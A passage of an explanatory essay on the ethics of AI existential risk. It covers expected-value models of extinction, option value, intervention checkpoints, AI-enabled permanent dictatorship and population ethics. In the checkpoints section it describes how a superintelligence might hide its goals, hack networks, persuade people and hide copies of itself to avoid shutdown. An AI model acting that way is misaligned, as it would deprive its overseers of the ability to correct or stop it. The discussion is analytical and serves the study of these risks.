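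No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked related questions in the United States and China but did not ask participants to compare the two differences. In each of three samples, between 66 and 70 percent said that extinction within the next century would be bad. On average, Americans ranked preventing extinction sixth in importance among eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

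In another American sample, the median participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent and said that it would have to be 30 percent before preventing extinction became society's highest priority. Someone who thought that no amount of ordinary harm could outweigh extinction would not require the chance to be that high. But people's answers on this subject aren't very consistent, and 63 percent of the same sample agreed that reducing the risk should already be the very highest priority.

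### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future lives count and that people should maximize expected value. He argues in *High risk, low reward* that preventing extinction may still be much less valuable than Bostrom's number implies, because humanity has to survive each century in turn to have a long future.

His simplest model, which he takes from the philosopher Toby Ord, assumes that every century of human existence has the same value *v* and that in every century there is the same chance *r* that humanity dies out. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − *r*, survives the next one as well with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

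*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

The future is worth only four times as much as one century if the risk is 20 percent per century, but 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1 percent.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and has no effect on later centuries. Humanity's chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. If it does survive, it gains this century, worth *v*, and the expected value of everything afterward, worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. These add up to *v*/*r*, so the value of the cut is

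*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The size of the risk cancels out of the calculation. Halving a risk of 20 percent adds ten percentage points to the chance of a future worth 5*v*, where *v* is the value of one century, so the gain is 0.5*v*. Halving a risk of 2 percent adds only one percentage point, but to the chance of a future worth 50*v*, so the gain is again 0.5*v*. Even eliminating this century's risk completely would gain only *v*.

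Thorstad then changes the model in ways that should favor his opponents. He lets the value of each century grow with the square of its distance from now, so that the tenth century is worth 100 times as much as the present one. A 10 percent cut in this century's risk is then worth 49,950*v* if the risk is 0.2 percent per century, but only 4.5*v* if it is 20 percent. Separately, he considers a 10 percent cut in the risk of every future century. At 20 percent per century, even this is worth only five-ninths of *v*. The people who worry most about extinction tend to give high estimates of the risk, but in these models, reducing the risk is less valuable when the risk is high.

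Economists have found a similar effect. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) finds that the prospect of extinction makes people give less weight to the future in every scenario considered, because it is better to consume before the disaster. People who know they will die can at least partly make up for it by having children, but extinction would kill the children too.

Thorstad's result depends on the assumption that the risk stays high after this century. Many of his opponents believe in a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. If the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and 0.01 percent per century forever after, a 10 percent cut in this century's risk is worth 160*v* instead of 0.1*v*. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the cut is worth 27*v*, and if it lasts fifty, it is worth 0.1*v*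 again. Thorstad compares this to a person's own life. If you had a 20 percent chance of dying each day this weekend and could expect a long life afterward, you would do a great deal to survive the weekend, but if the same daily risk lasted a year, you would do better to enjoy the time you had left.

Bostrom's figure of 10^16 lives requires extinction risk to become extremely low. Humanity could expect a future of a billion years only if the risk held constant at about one in ten million per century. Ord puts the risk from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes at about one in ten thousand for the next century. If that rate never changed, and humanity eliminated every danger of its own making, it could expect about a million more years, which is still a very long future but a thousandth as long as the one Bostrom assumed.

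Thorstad considers three reasons to expect the risk to fall and finds all of them inconclusive. The first is that humanity will become wiser, but he says its proponents do not explain why this would happen or how it would reduce the risk by so much. The second comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, in which consumption creates the danger. As societies get richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that pessimists mostly fear new technology rather than consumption, and that countries have an incentive to leave the cost of safety to others. The third reason is that humans will settle other planets. This would help against asteroids, but he doubts that a superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists".

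In a footnote he sets aside a fourth reason, that AI itself might end the dangerous period by putting civilization under a single entity capable of managing the other risks. He says it raises questions too difficult to address in a paper. But for AI this may be the most important reason, and Rendall's objection in *Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024) focuses on it. Rendall distinguishes risks that continue for as long as people are exposed to them, such as nuclear war, from risks that come with a transition. Artificial superintelligence might kill everyone when it arrives, but if humanity survives its arrival, the danger may not return every century. Superintelligence might also turn out to be impossible, in which case it never posed a danger. If a benign one did arrive, it might permanently suppress other risks. Rendall gives a probability of five or ten percent that something, whether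 AI, space settlement or an unforeseen development, will secure humanity's long-term survival.

Even a modest probability of this sort makes a large difference. If there is a 5 percent chance of the two-century version above and a 95 percent chance that the risk stays at 20 percent forever, the 10 percent cut is worth about 8*v*, which is a twentieth of the optimistic figure but 80 times the pessimistic one. Thorstad has replied to such arguments that uncertainty about the time of perils could lower his opponents' estimates by "say, 3-10 orders of magnitude", and that it matters how soon and how far the risk is supposed to fall. A probability of 5 percent lowers the estimate by a little more than one order of magnitude, so the two sides need to settle how likely a large and early fall in risk is. Rendall calls his own figure a subjective judgment, and a better one cannot be derived from the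 algebra.

### Science, culture and the survival of humanity

Parfit expected a second group to agree with him for a different reason. These people see little value in the mere sum of happiness and care most about what Sidgwick called the "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts and moral progress. For them, extinction is so bad because it would prevent the greatest achievements, which would have come in future centuries. Parfit thought non-religious ethics especially had its greatest achievements ahead of it, and described it as the youngest and least advanced of the sciences.

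The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gave a reason that concerns people alive today. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asked readers to imagine that they will live out their full lives but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. He also imagined a second case, in which everyone becomes infertile, so nobody dies early but no more children are born. Scheffler thought that in either case, many people would lose interest in much of what they do. It would seem pointless to begin research on a cancer cure that might take fifty years, and perhaps even to write a novel. If he is right, much of the value people find in their lives depends on others living after them.

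Scheffler's reason does not require counting people who will never be born. But the loss it identifies is far smaller than Bostrom's number, since it falls only on the 8 billion or so people now alive, whose projects would lose their point. It makes extinction worse than the deaths it involves by some amount, but a war that killed 99 percent of people would also ruin a great many projects.

Johann Frick, in "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017), argued that humanity is valuable for its own sake and that the right response to this value is to try to sustain it. People who value a species of tiger in this way want it to survive, but they don't necessarily want as many tigers as possible. Similarly, someone can care about humanity's survival without thinking that every additional happy life makes the world better.

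Frick's view is the best case for saying that extinction differs in kind. A war that kills 99 percent of people leaves humanity in existence, and if humanity recovers each time, no number of such wars destroys what he values. Parfit's second step, from that war to extinction, therefore involves a principle that the first step does not. But this second principle doesn't have to outweigh everything else. A linguist may want a dying language to survive for its own sake and still not think its survival is worth a single death. Those who think the survival of humanity, or of science, outweighs any number of deaths can at least point out that these belong to a different category from individual lives. Parfit found such claims more plausible when the things compared belong to different categories. But people who hold this view would have to accept the deaths of 7.92 billion people if the only alternative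 were losing humanity or science.

These views also differ on which AI catastrophes would be worst. If the value at stake is scientific discovery, it might survive a takeover, because the machines that replaced humanity could continue physics and mathematics. For Frick, the loss of humanity would be just as great however much the machines discovered. If humans instead survived under the permanent control of machines, humanity would still exist, but its hope of moral progress toward a just society might be gone.

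### Scale does not follow the line

Grey and Segerie (2025) sort AI risks by severity in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. They write that local harms, such as biased hiring software and leaks of personal data, already affect thousands to hundreds of thousands of people. They call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population but recovery is possible. On these figures, the worst future harms would affect at least tens of thousands of times as many people as present ones, even counting only people alive today.

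Small harms can still add up to a very large total when a system has many users. Software that wastes one hour of each of a billion people's lives wastes about 114,000 years, or roughly 1,400 lives of 80 years. Whether that is as bad as 1,400 deaths depends on whether small losses to many people can add up in this way, as with the headaches. Some of Grey and Segerie's catastrophic examples, such as surveillance that lets authoritarian governments control hundreds of millions of people, also don't obviously require AI that surpasses humans.

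Much more advanced AI could also cause accidents that kill a few thousand people without harming the rest of humanity. So scale distinguishes extinction from smaller harms, but not future AI from present AI. If we judge risks by scale, or by the separate value Frick sees in humanity's survival, loss of control over AI belongs with nuclear war and engineered pandemics, as it does under Jonas's prohibition.

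Still, a policy that reduced the chance that everyone dies this century by one percentage point would prevent 80 million deaths in expectation, the same number of people as in Parfit's last step. Anyone who thinks such a reduction is achievable has a strong reason to pursue it, even without counting future lives. Thorstad grants that some efforts may be cheap enough that their benefits to people alive today would justify them.

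Counting future lives makes the most difference when a project can reduce the risk of extinction only slightly. Suppose that a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten billion. If only deaths count, it saves 0.8 lives in expectation, and the money should go instead to a charity that can save two lives with it. If 10^16 future lives count as well, and nothing else threatens them, the project saves a million lives in expectation. If the risk of extinction instead stays at 20 percent in every century, and each century is worth 8 billion lives, the project saves four lives in expectation.

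## Harms that cannot be undone

Extinction is permanent as well as large, and its permanence might set long-term AI risk apart. Parliaments can repeal bad laws and economies can recover from crashes, but nobody could bring humanity back. However, "irreversible" can mean several things, and present AI harms are often irreversible in some of those senses.

A harm can be irreparable for its victim. If the Dutch authorities took a five-year-old into care and returned her at eleven, the state can pay off her parents' debts but cannot give the family back those six years. A whole society can also suffer a permanent loss. Spanish colonizers burned Maya books in the sixteenth century, and scholars know of only four that survive. Nobody will ever read the others, but people can still learn to take better care of the books they have. Losing the ability to correct its mistakes would be worse for a society,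 because every later mistake would then be permanent too.

| Case | Irreparable for its victims | Society never recovers | No way to correct later mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childcare benefits scandal | Yes, at least for families that lost years together | No | No |
| Burning of the Maya books | Yes | Yes, the contents are gone | No |
| Lasting AI-supported dictatorship | Yes, for those who live and die under it | Yes, for as long as it lasts | Yes |
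| Human extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Dutch society could correct its mistakes, though slowly. The scandal took years to come to light, but the government then fell, and a newspaper was free to report that the compensation scheme had apparently gone wrong too.

Whether a harm is irreversible also depends on who suffers it. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) calls a risk "endurable" if the people affected could recover from the damage or cope with it, and "terminal" if it would kill them or permanently ruin their prospects. By these definitions, a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be endurable for humanity but terminal for many of its victims. Any wrongful death or lost childhood is irreparable for the person who suffers it, so irreparable harm to individuals does not separate long-term AI risk from present harms. Losing the ability to correct mistakes is a better candidate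 for what separates them.

Even extinction may not be the end of civilization. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not develop advanced technology while the Earth remained habitable. If none did, he thinks there is about an even chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. If these replacements were as good as human civilization, preventing extinction might be about 75 percent less valuable than if nothing would replace us. This would not reassure anyone who, like Frick, values humanity for its own sake.

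### Option value

Economists worked out in the 1970s how much difference irreversibility should make to a decision. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in the same year, studied choices such as whether to build on a wilderness. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses the example of clearing a forest for farming. The owners can predict the harvests fairly well, but they don't yet know whether the forest contains anything valuable, such as genetic information. If they clear it now, they can't preserve it later, but if they wait, they can still do either and may learn what the forest is worth.

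The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose that a company can deploy a system for two periods. If the system is sound, it produces a benefit of 10 in each period. But there is a probability of 0.2 that it is faulty and does damage of 30 in each period. The company has these options:

- **Deploy now, with no way to withdraw the system:** 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × (−60) = 4
- **Deploy now, and withdraw it after one period if it is faulty:** 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × (−30) = 10
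- **Wait for one period, learn the truth, and deploy only if the system is sound:** 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

If the company can withdraw the system, it should deploy now, because deploying is worth 10 and waiting is worth 8. If it can't, deploying is worth only 4, so it should wait. The system is no more likely to be faulty in the second case and does no more damage per period, so the decision changes only because deployment is irreversible.

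The gain comes from what the company learns by waiting. If it learned nothing, deploying in the second period would have an expected benefit of 2, so learning the truth adds 6. Waiting also gives up the first period's expected benefit of 2, so its net advantage over deploying irreversibly now is 4. Economists have called both the 6 and the 4 "option value", and Traeger (2014) explains how the two are related in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*.

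None of this requires a new moral principle. The company still maximizes expected value, and the only change is that it accounts for what it could learn and do later. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that the result doesn't depend on disliking risk. Option value therefore makes a difference of degree, and in practice it can be small. In a study of Costa Rican forests described in the OECD chapter, option value justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

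Waiting has option value only if the company can learn something in the meantime. If nobody can discover the fault without deploying the system, waiting is worth 2 and deploying irreversibly is worth 4, so the company should deploy. If the company has a probability *q* of learning whether the system has the fault while it waits, waiting is worth 2 + 6*q*, which is more than 4 when *q* is greater than one third. The case for delaying an irreversible deployment therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from tests beforehand.

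The example also shows how calling society's decision "reversible" can mislead. The option worth 10 includes a one-in-five chance that the system does damage of 30 before the company withdraws it. If that damage consists of wrongful debts and broken families, withdrawing the system will not undo it, and the people harmed first may never recover.

### Trial and error

Bostrom argued in his 2002 paper that we cannot approach existential risks by trial and error, because "there is no opportunity to learn from errors". People learned to cope with car accidents, droughts and epidemics by going through many of them, but they can't learn this way from a disaster that leaves no survivors. He considers the first atomic bomb test to have been the first existential risk that humans created, since there was some concern at the time that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible,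 but physicists could only find that out safely by doing the calculations before the test.

This follows from expected value and does not require a new decision rule. Trial and error provides information, which is useful only to someone who can still act on it. In the example above, the company is conducting a trial because it can withdraw its system. If it could not, it would learn just as much about the fault but could do nothing about it, so waiting would have the higher expected value. Bostrom's claim is therefore a mid-level principle of the sort he and Yudkowsky described, and it might require developers to find dangerous flaws before deployment.

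Bostrom (2013) recommended "maxipok", the rule of maximizing the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Taken literally, this rule can conflict with maximizing expected value. For example, a policy might raise humanity's chance of survival from 90 to 90.1 percent but make the whole future half as good. Maxipok favors the policy, although it cuts the expected value of the future almost in half. But Bostrom means maxipok as a guide for people who already want to do as much good as possible. Bostrom (2003) had derived a similar maxim, "Minimize existential risk!", from the utilitarian aim of maximizing expected utility.

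To find a real change of rule, we need a case in which waiting would teach the company nothing. Deploying irreversibly is then worth 4 and waiting is worth 2. Someone who still refuses to deploy is applying something like Jonas's prohibition on gambling with humanity's existence. When extinction is at stake, this prohibition and expected-value reasoning will often agree, because replacing the −30 with a large enough loss makes the expected value of deployment negative. Where they disagree, irreversibility alone does not justify the prohibition, so it needs a separate defense.

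### Chances to intervene

Humanity might not lose control of AI in one irreversible step. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, published in July 2023, that there would be "natural checkpoints" along the way. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and data centers, so a superintelligent machine would have a reason to keep people alive until it had a fully automated economy, in which machines ran the mines, ships, power plants and chip factories. Richards and colleagues expected this to take a long time, and people could stop at each major step. Governments can also decide not to give a machine control of weapons of mass destruction, which it could use to kill large numbers of people.

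If this is right, losing control is less like one irreversible deployment and more like a series of decisions that people can reconsider. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument with five checkpoints:

1. whether to build a superintelligence
2. whether to give up control of the resources it needs
3. whether to automate the economy completely
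4. whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction
5. whether to shut it down if it becomes dangerous

They are not convinced by the four checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists. Without being granted access to anything, it could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it and hack into military networks. It could also foresee attempts to switch it off and hide copies of itself in many places. They find the decision whether to build it a more promising checkpoint, but developers would have to recognize that they are about to create something dangerous and then agree not to. AI models have surprised their makers with new abilities, and no leading lab joined when a 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development.

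Part of this reply depends on the definition of superintelligence. If a machine greatly exceeds humans in virtually everything, including persuasion and planning, it is no surprise that humans cannot stop it. But we cannot infer from the definition how quickly such a machine could replace the factories and power plants it relies on, or how long AI will first be dangerous but still possible to stop. Checkpoints are more useful during that earlier period, which will be shorter the faster AI improves.

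Five checkpoints also offer less protection than they might seem to, because their failures are unlikely to be independent. An AI that hides its goals at one checkpoint will probably hide them at the next, and a company that ignores one warning because it fears its competitors will still fear them when the next warning comes. With a 50 percent chance of failure at each checkpoint, all five would fail about 3 percent of the time if the failures were independent, but 50 percent of the time if a single cause like these made them all fail together.

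### Could AI make a dictatorship permanent?

A dictatorship that never ended would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed almost nobody. Its subjects might be healthy and well fed but unable to replace their rulers or correct the regime's mistakes. This would be lock-in, a state of society that resists change for a very long time.

Past dictatorships have ended because the dictator died, supporters defected, or foreign armies invaded. Advanced AI might prevent all of these. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a regime can't easily keep its human supporters loyal, but could ensure the loyalty of AI supporters much more easily. A government might also depend less on its people's cooperation if machines did most of the work, a possibility that *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) explores.

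In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill draws on earlier work by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman to describe how a world government could make a constitution permanent. The government would train an AI that understands the constitution and aims to enforce it. It would then put this AI in charge of robot soldiers and police, and store copies in several places so that no accident could destroy them all. Whenever a later version might have drifted from its original purpose, the government would load the original AI to check the later one.

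The rulers might also last as long as their laws. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A regime that could choose the preferences of new citizens, whether AIs or eventually human children, wouldn't need a secret police, because its citizens would sincerely support it. It would not need all of this technology at the start. Leaders who were secure for ten years could use that time to make themselves secure for another twenty, and then another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

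The argument that AI could make a dictatorship permanent assumes that developers can give an AI a goal and be sure the AI will keep it, while the loss-of-control argument assumes that they might fail. So research that makes AI more obedient reduces the risk of an AI takeover but could make a permanent dictatorship easier to build. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that even if the United States won a race to build superintelligence and kept it under control, liberal democracy would be unlikely to survive the resulting concentration of power.

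However, concentrated power need not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail. MacAskill offers explanations, but they rely on technology that nobody has built. He is not confident that these events will happen, only that they are likely enough to be worth working on. He also sees no clear boundary between lock-in and other lasting effects. Whether a regime lasts 50 years, 500 years or a million is a difference of degree, although a long enough regime will outlive everyone who might have hoped to see it fall.

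There is some evidence about a milder form of lock-in, in which AI makes people's opinions more alike and harder to change. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, start with a mathematical model. A chatbot learns what its users believe, and the users then treat its answers as independent evidence, so they unknowingly count their own opinions twice. Let *N* − 1 be the number of users, λ₁ the weight the chatbot gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the chatbot's, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. The group becomes confident of something false whenever

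(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, this happens if both weights are slightly above 0.1. Below the threshold, the group eventually finds the truth. In the real world, forces such as fact-checking also pull people toward the truth, and Qiu and colleagues leave open how strong these forces are.

They then simulated 100 people with a small language model and had them consult an "authority" that only summarized the group's opinions. On all four topics tested, opinions converged near one extreme. This shows how language models behave when told to trust an expert, and humans may behave differently.

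Qiu and colleagues found mixed evidence in data from real users. They analyzed a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and versions of ChatGPT, and measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' messages. Variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. At each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one, the trend turned downward. Among the most active users, all six measures indicated a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence preliminary. One year of data could not show that a change is permanent, and people may also have begun to use chatbots for different tasks, which could explain some of the change.

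If the effect is real, chatbots that millions of people already use are causing it, so lock-in is not only a long-term risk. Its most extreme forms, however, require advanced AI.

### The irreversible costs of delay

Waiting can also cause harm that cannot be undone. About 170,000 people die every day, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that a superintelligence could save many such people by curing diseases and reversing aging. Bostrom compares the decision to build one to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He prefers this analogy to critics' comparison with Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe.

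His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that everyone could have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old forever, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when

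(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 percent. That threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If a superintelligence would extend the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the risk would have to be below one third.

Bostrom then allows for a delay during which researchers make AI safer. In most of the cases he considers, the best delay is less than ten years. A long wait gains little if safety research progresses very slowly, and a short wait is enough if it progresses very quickly. Under many assumptions, he recommends developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. This fits the logic of option value if researchers can learn more from a finished system than from speculating about one.

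These calculations count only people who are alive now. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live and found that reducing existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than 10 million years. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he does not claim that counting only existing people is correct, although it may be part of a more plausible view. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström still finds the argument for speed "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

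Some delay in developing superintelligence could be worthwhile even for people alive today. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8 percent of the world's population. Even if a superintelligence would have prevented all of these deaths, a year's delay that reduced the risk of extinction from 10 to 9 percent would save more lives in expectation than would be lost, because one percent of 8 billion people is 80 million.

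People who die during a delay cannot be brought back, but the survivors can end the delay whenever they decide that AI is safe enough. Nobody could reverse the launch of a machine that took over the world. In the company example, waiting would still be better than an irreversible deployment even if waiting caused permanent losses of up to 4. But a pause could become hard to end, for example if a powerful agency grew up to enforce it. Forethought's *Better Futures* lists making commitments explicitly temporary as one way to keep humanity's options open. If a pause expired after five years unless renewed, governments would have to look at the evidence again before extending it.

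## Who is affected: living people, future people and AI systems

Bostrom counts only people alive now when he argues for launching a superintelligence soon, but in his older argument for accepting very long delays he counted everyone who might ever live. People who want to give future generations less weight usually argue that future people have lower moral status, that they do not exist yet, or that they may never exist. People often confuse these claims, but only the last creates a real difficulty.

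### Harming people who do not exist yet

Few philosophers think that future people have lower moral status than living people. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), which argues for giving priority to the far future, assumes that well-being counts equally whenever it occurs. It says that moral philosophers almost universally accept this assumption, though economists are more divided.

It also makes little difference that the victims do not exist yet. Parfit imagined leaving broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. If he had buried the glass safely, the same child would have walked through the wood unharmed, so he has harmed that child. Parfit compared distance in time to distance in space. A man who shoots an arrow into a faraway wood, when he should have known that someone might be there, can't excuse himself by saying that the person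 he hit was far away.

Cost-benefit analysts often reduce the weight of later effects by a fixed percentage per year. Parfit pointed out that at 5 percent, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. Distant effects are usually harder to predict, but an analyst can allow for that by giving them a lower probability, and the uncertainty doesn't justify treating a death that will certainly happen in 2526 as trivial.

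Present AI harms can also affect people who did not exist when the wrongdoing began. The Dutch childcare benefits affair dates to 2004, so a five-year-old whom the authorities took into care in 2015 was born about six years after it started. Being born later does not weaken her complaint against the state.

### The non-identity problem

The claim that future people may never exist is harder to deal with, because what we do now affects who they will be. Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if your parents had conceived a child a few months earlier or later, that child would not have been you. Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* gives the example of the 1974 British miners' strike, which closed television down an hour early and so affected the timing of thousands of conceptions.

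A major decision about AI would affect far more. Suppose a government has to choose between a fast policy and a slow one. Under the fast policy, companies automate every job as soon as a machine can do it, and public agencies hand their decisions over to AI systems. Under the slow one, both changes take decades. The fast policy makes people somewhat richer for a century. It also changes where they work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after 150 years nobody is alive who would have existed under the slow policy. By then, a small elite that nobody can remove controls the AI systems. Most people are poor and have no political rights, but they love their families and are glad to be alive.

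It seems obvious that the government wronged these people by choosing the fast policy. But there is an argument that it did not:

1. A choice can be wrong only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist.
2. The fast policy was not worse for the people alive when the government chose it, since it made them richer.
3. It was not worse for the people who live under the elite either. Their lives are worth living, and under the slow policy they would never have been born.
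4. So the government did nothing wrong.

This is the non-identity problem. The first premise expresses a person-affecting view, and many philosophers reject it because they can't accept the conclusion.

Parfit compared a risky energy policy, which has the same structure as the fast AI policy, with a lazy technician who fails to check a tank of nuclear waste. In both cases, radiation kills and injures thousands of people two centuries later. The technician's victims would have existed anyway and escaped harm if he had checked the tank, whereas the energy policy affects who is born, and its victims would not have existed without it. Parfit was inclined to think that the objection to the policy is just as strong as the objection to the technician's choice.

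He also imagined a government that can afford only one of two medical programs. The first would test pregnant women for a condition that gives their child a disability, and treat those who have it. The second would test women who are planning to conceive, and warn those with a different condition that has the same effect to wait two months, until it has passed. Either program would mean that 1,000 children a year are born without the disability instead of 1,000 with it. If the government cancels the first program, those born with the disability can truly say that they would have been healthy if it had gone ahead. If it cancels the second, nobody can say this, because waiting would have produced different children. Parfit judged the two programs equally worthwhile, though he knew people who did not share his intuition.

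The non-identity problem does not separate long-term AI risk from present harms. Suppose a Dutch couple divorced in 2012 under the strain of the tax authority's demands, and the woman had a daughter with a new partner in 2016. The daughter may grow up in a household with heavy debts, but without those demands she would not exist. But the problem hardly arises if an AI kills everyone ten years from now. About 130 million babies are born each year, so more than four in five of the victims would be people alive today.

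### What the main views imply

The simplest solution is to stop asking whether an outcome is worse for anyone in particular. On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, whoever has it. The fast policy was therefore wrong if the slow one would have led to an equally large population of happier people. The total view also implies that extinction would be an enormous loss if future lives would be good, because there would be so many of them.

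However, the total view leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Suppose that 10 billion people have wonderful lives, each with a value of 100, for a total of 1 trillion. A population of 2 trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, each with a value of 1, has a total of 2 trillion, so the total view ranks it higher. The average view, which ranks populations by average value instead, avoids this result. But it forbids having a very happy child if everyone else is even happier, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains.

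Person-affecting views appeal to people who find it strange to have a duty to fill the world with happy people. The philosopher Jan Narveson said that we are in favor of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. On such a view, extinction is terrible for those it kills, but the absence of later generations is not bad for anyone.

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* argues that people who hold person-affecting views still have reason to care about AI risks beyond their own lifetimes, because those risks include permanently bad futures. If civilization would continue even after a superintelligent machine or a dictator took over, many people will live in the future either way, and our choices affect how well they live. On most views about population, a good life for them would be better than a bad one.

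But "narrow" person-affecting views can't compare two futures that contain different people, so they give no reason to prefer the slow AI policy. "Wide" versions avoid this by matching each person in one future with someone in the other and comparing how well off the two are. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* dismisses narrow views as implausible for this reason. David Boonin accepts that choices like the fast policy are not wrong. He thinks we recoil from this conclusion because in ordinary life, people who are badly off have usually been made worse off by something, and we forget that these cases are different. The encyclopedia entry replies that philosophers who have the difference clearly in mind still think the choice is wrong.

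Many people also believe in an asymmetry between happy and miserable lives. It seems wrong to create a child who will suffer so much that their life is worse than no life at all, but it doesn't seem wrong to decide against having a child who would be happy. Suppose a trillion people will live if humanity survives, 990 billion of them with happy lives and 10 billion with lives worse than nothing. On a strict version of the asymmetry, the miserable lives count against humanity's survival and the happy ones don't count in its favor. Extinction would then be an improvement, apart from the interests of people already alive. Someone who believes in the asymmetry can avoid this awkward result by allowing happy lives to offset miserable ones, but then has to explain why happy lives can do this if they provide no reason to create them.

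Another response is that an act can wrong people without making them worse off. Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who accept $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave. The child's life is worth living, and the child would not have existed without the contract. Some philosophers say the couple still violates the child's right not to be made a slave. James Woodward supported this view with the example of an airline agent who refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The agent wrongs him even if the plane crashes and kills everyone on board. Similarly, the fast AI policy might violate the political rights of those who live under the elite. Parfit objected that people who are glad to exist might waive such a right. His objection is less convincing for political rights, since being glad to be alive doesn't imply consent to a dictatorship.

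| View | Future generations never exist | Permanent bad future, but lives are worth living | Permanent future of lives worse than nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Enormous loss if their lives would have been good | Much worse than a good future of the same size, but better than extinction | Worse than extinction |
| Narrow person-affecting view | Not bad | No worse than a good future with different people | Disputed |
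| Wide person-affecting view | Not bad | Worse than a good future | Worse than a good future |
| Strict asymmetry | Good if it prevents any miserable lives | No objection from the asymmetry itself | Bad |
| Rights-based view | Violates no rights of people who are never born | Wrong if it violates the rights of those living in it | Wrong if it violates the rights of those living in it |

The case for preventing a permanent bad future therefore holds under more moral theories than the case for ensuring that future generations exist. Some philosophers combine these views by giving extra weight to people who will exist anyway and some weight to possible people. Even if a possible life counts for only a thousandth as much, enough possible lives can outweigh everyone now alive, so the ethical difference is again one of degree.

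Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, proves a series of impossibility results for people who want to reject longtermism on moral grounds, including those who hold person-affecting views. He argues that they must accept severe theoretical drawbacks, and that disputing the facts, such as how much we can influence the far future, is more promising. Thorstad's argument about the risk of extinction in later centuries is a factual objection of this kind.

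### What is wrong with extinction if possible people don't count

In 2017, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns examined four reasons why human extinction might be wrong: it would prevent many people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She assessed them using contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if nobody could justify it to each person it affects. Under this theory, only individuals can demand a justification, and people who never exist are not among them. She concluded that only the pain, deaths and trauma count.

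Contractualism can still protect future people, since only people who never exist have no complaint. In Parfit's example, the child who steps on the broken glass will exist and can object to someone having left it there.

On Finneron-Burns's account, how humanity dies out matters a great deal. If a machine kills everyone in a week, it wrongs 8 billion people. If it secretly makes everyone infertile, it wrongs those who wanted children, and perhaps also the last generation, who will grow old with nobody younger to look after them. But if people gradually stop having children because they prefer the company of AI, and robots care for the last of them until they die content, this might wrong nobody. On the total view, all three cases involve the same loss of future generations, and that loss is far larger than the harms to living people.

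In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) reply to Finneron-Burns and Frick that possible people might have a claim to come into existence. This would explain what is wrong with the contented last generation. But every child a couple decides not to have would then seem to have a complaint too, so the claim would have to be weak enough for ordinary reasons to override it.

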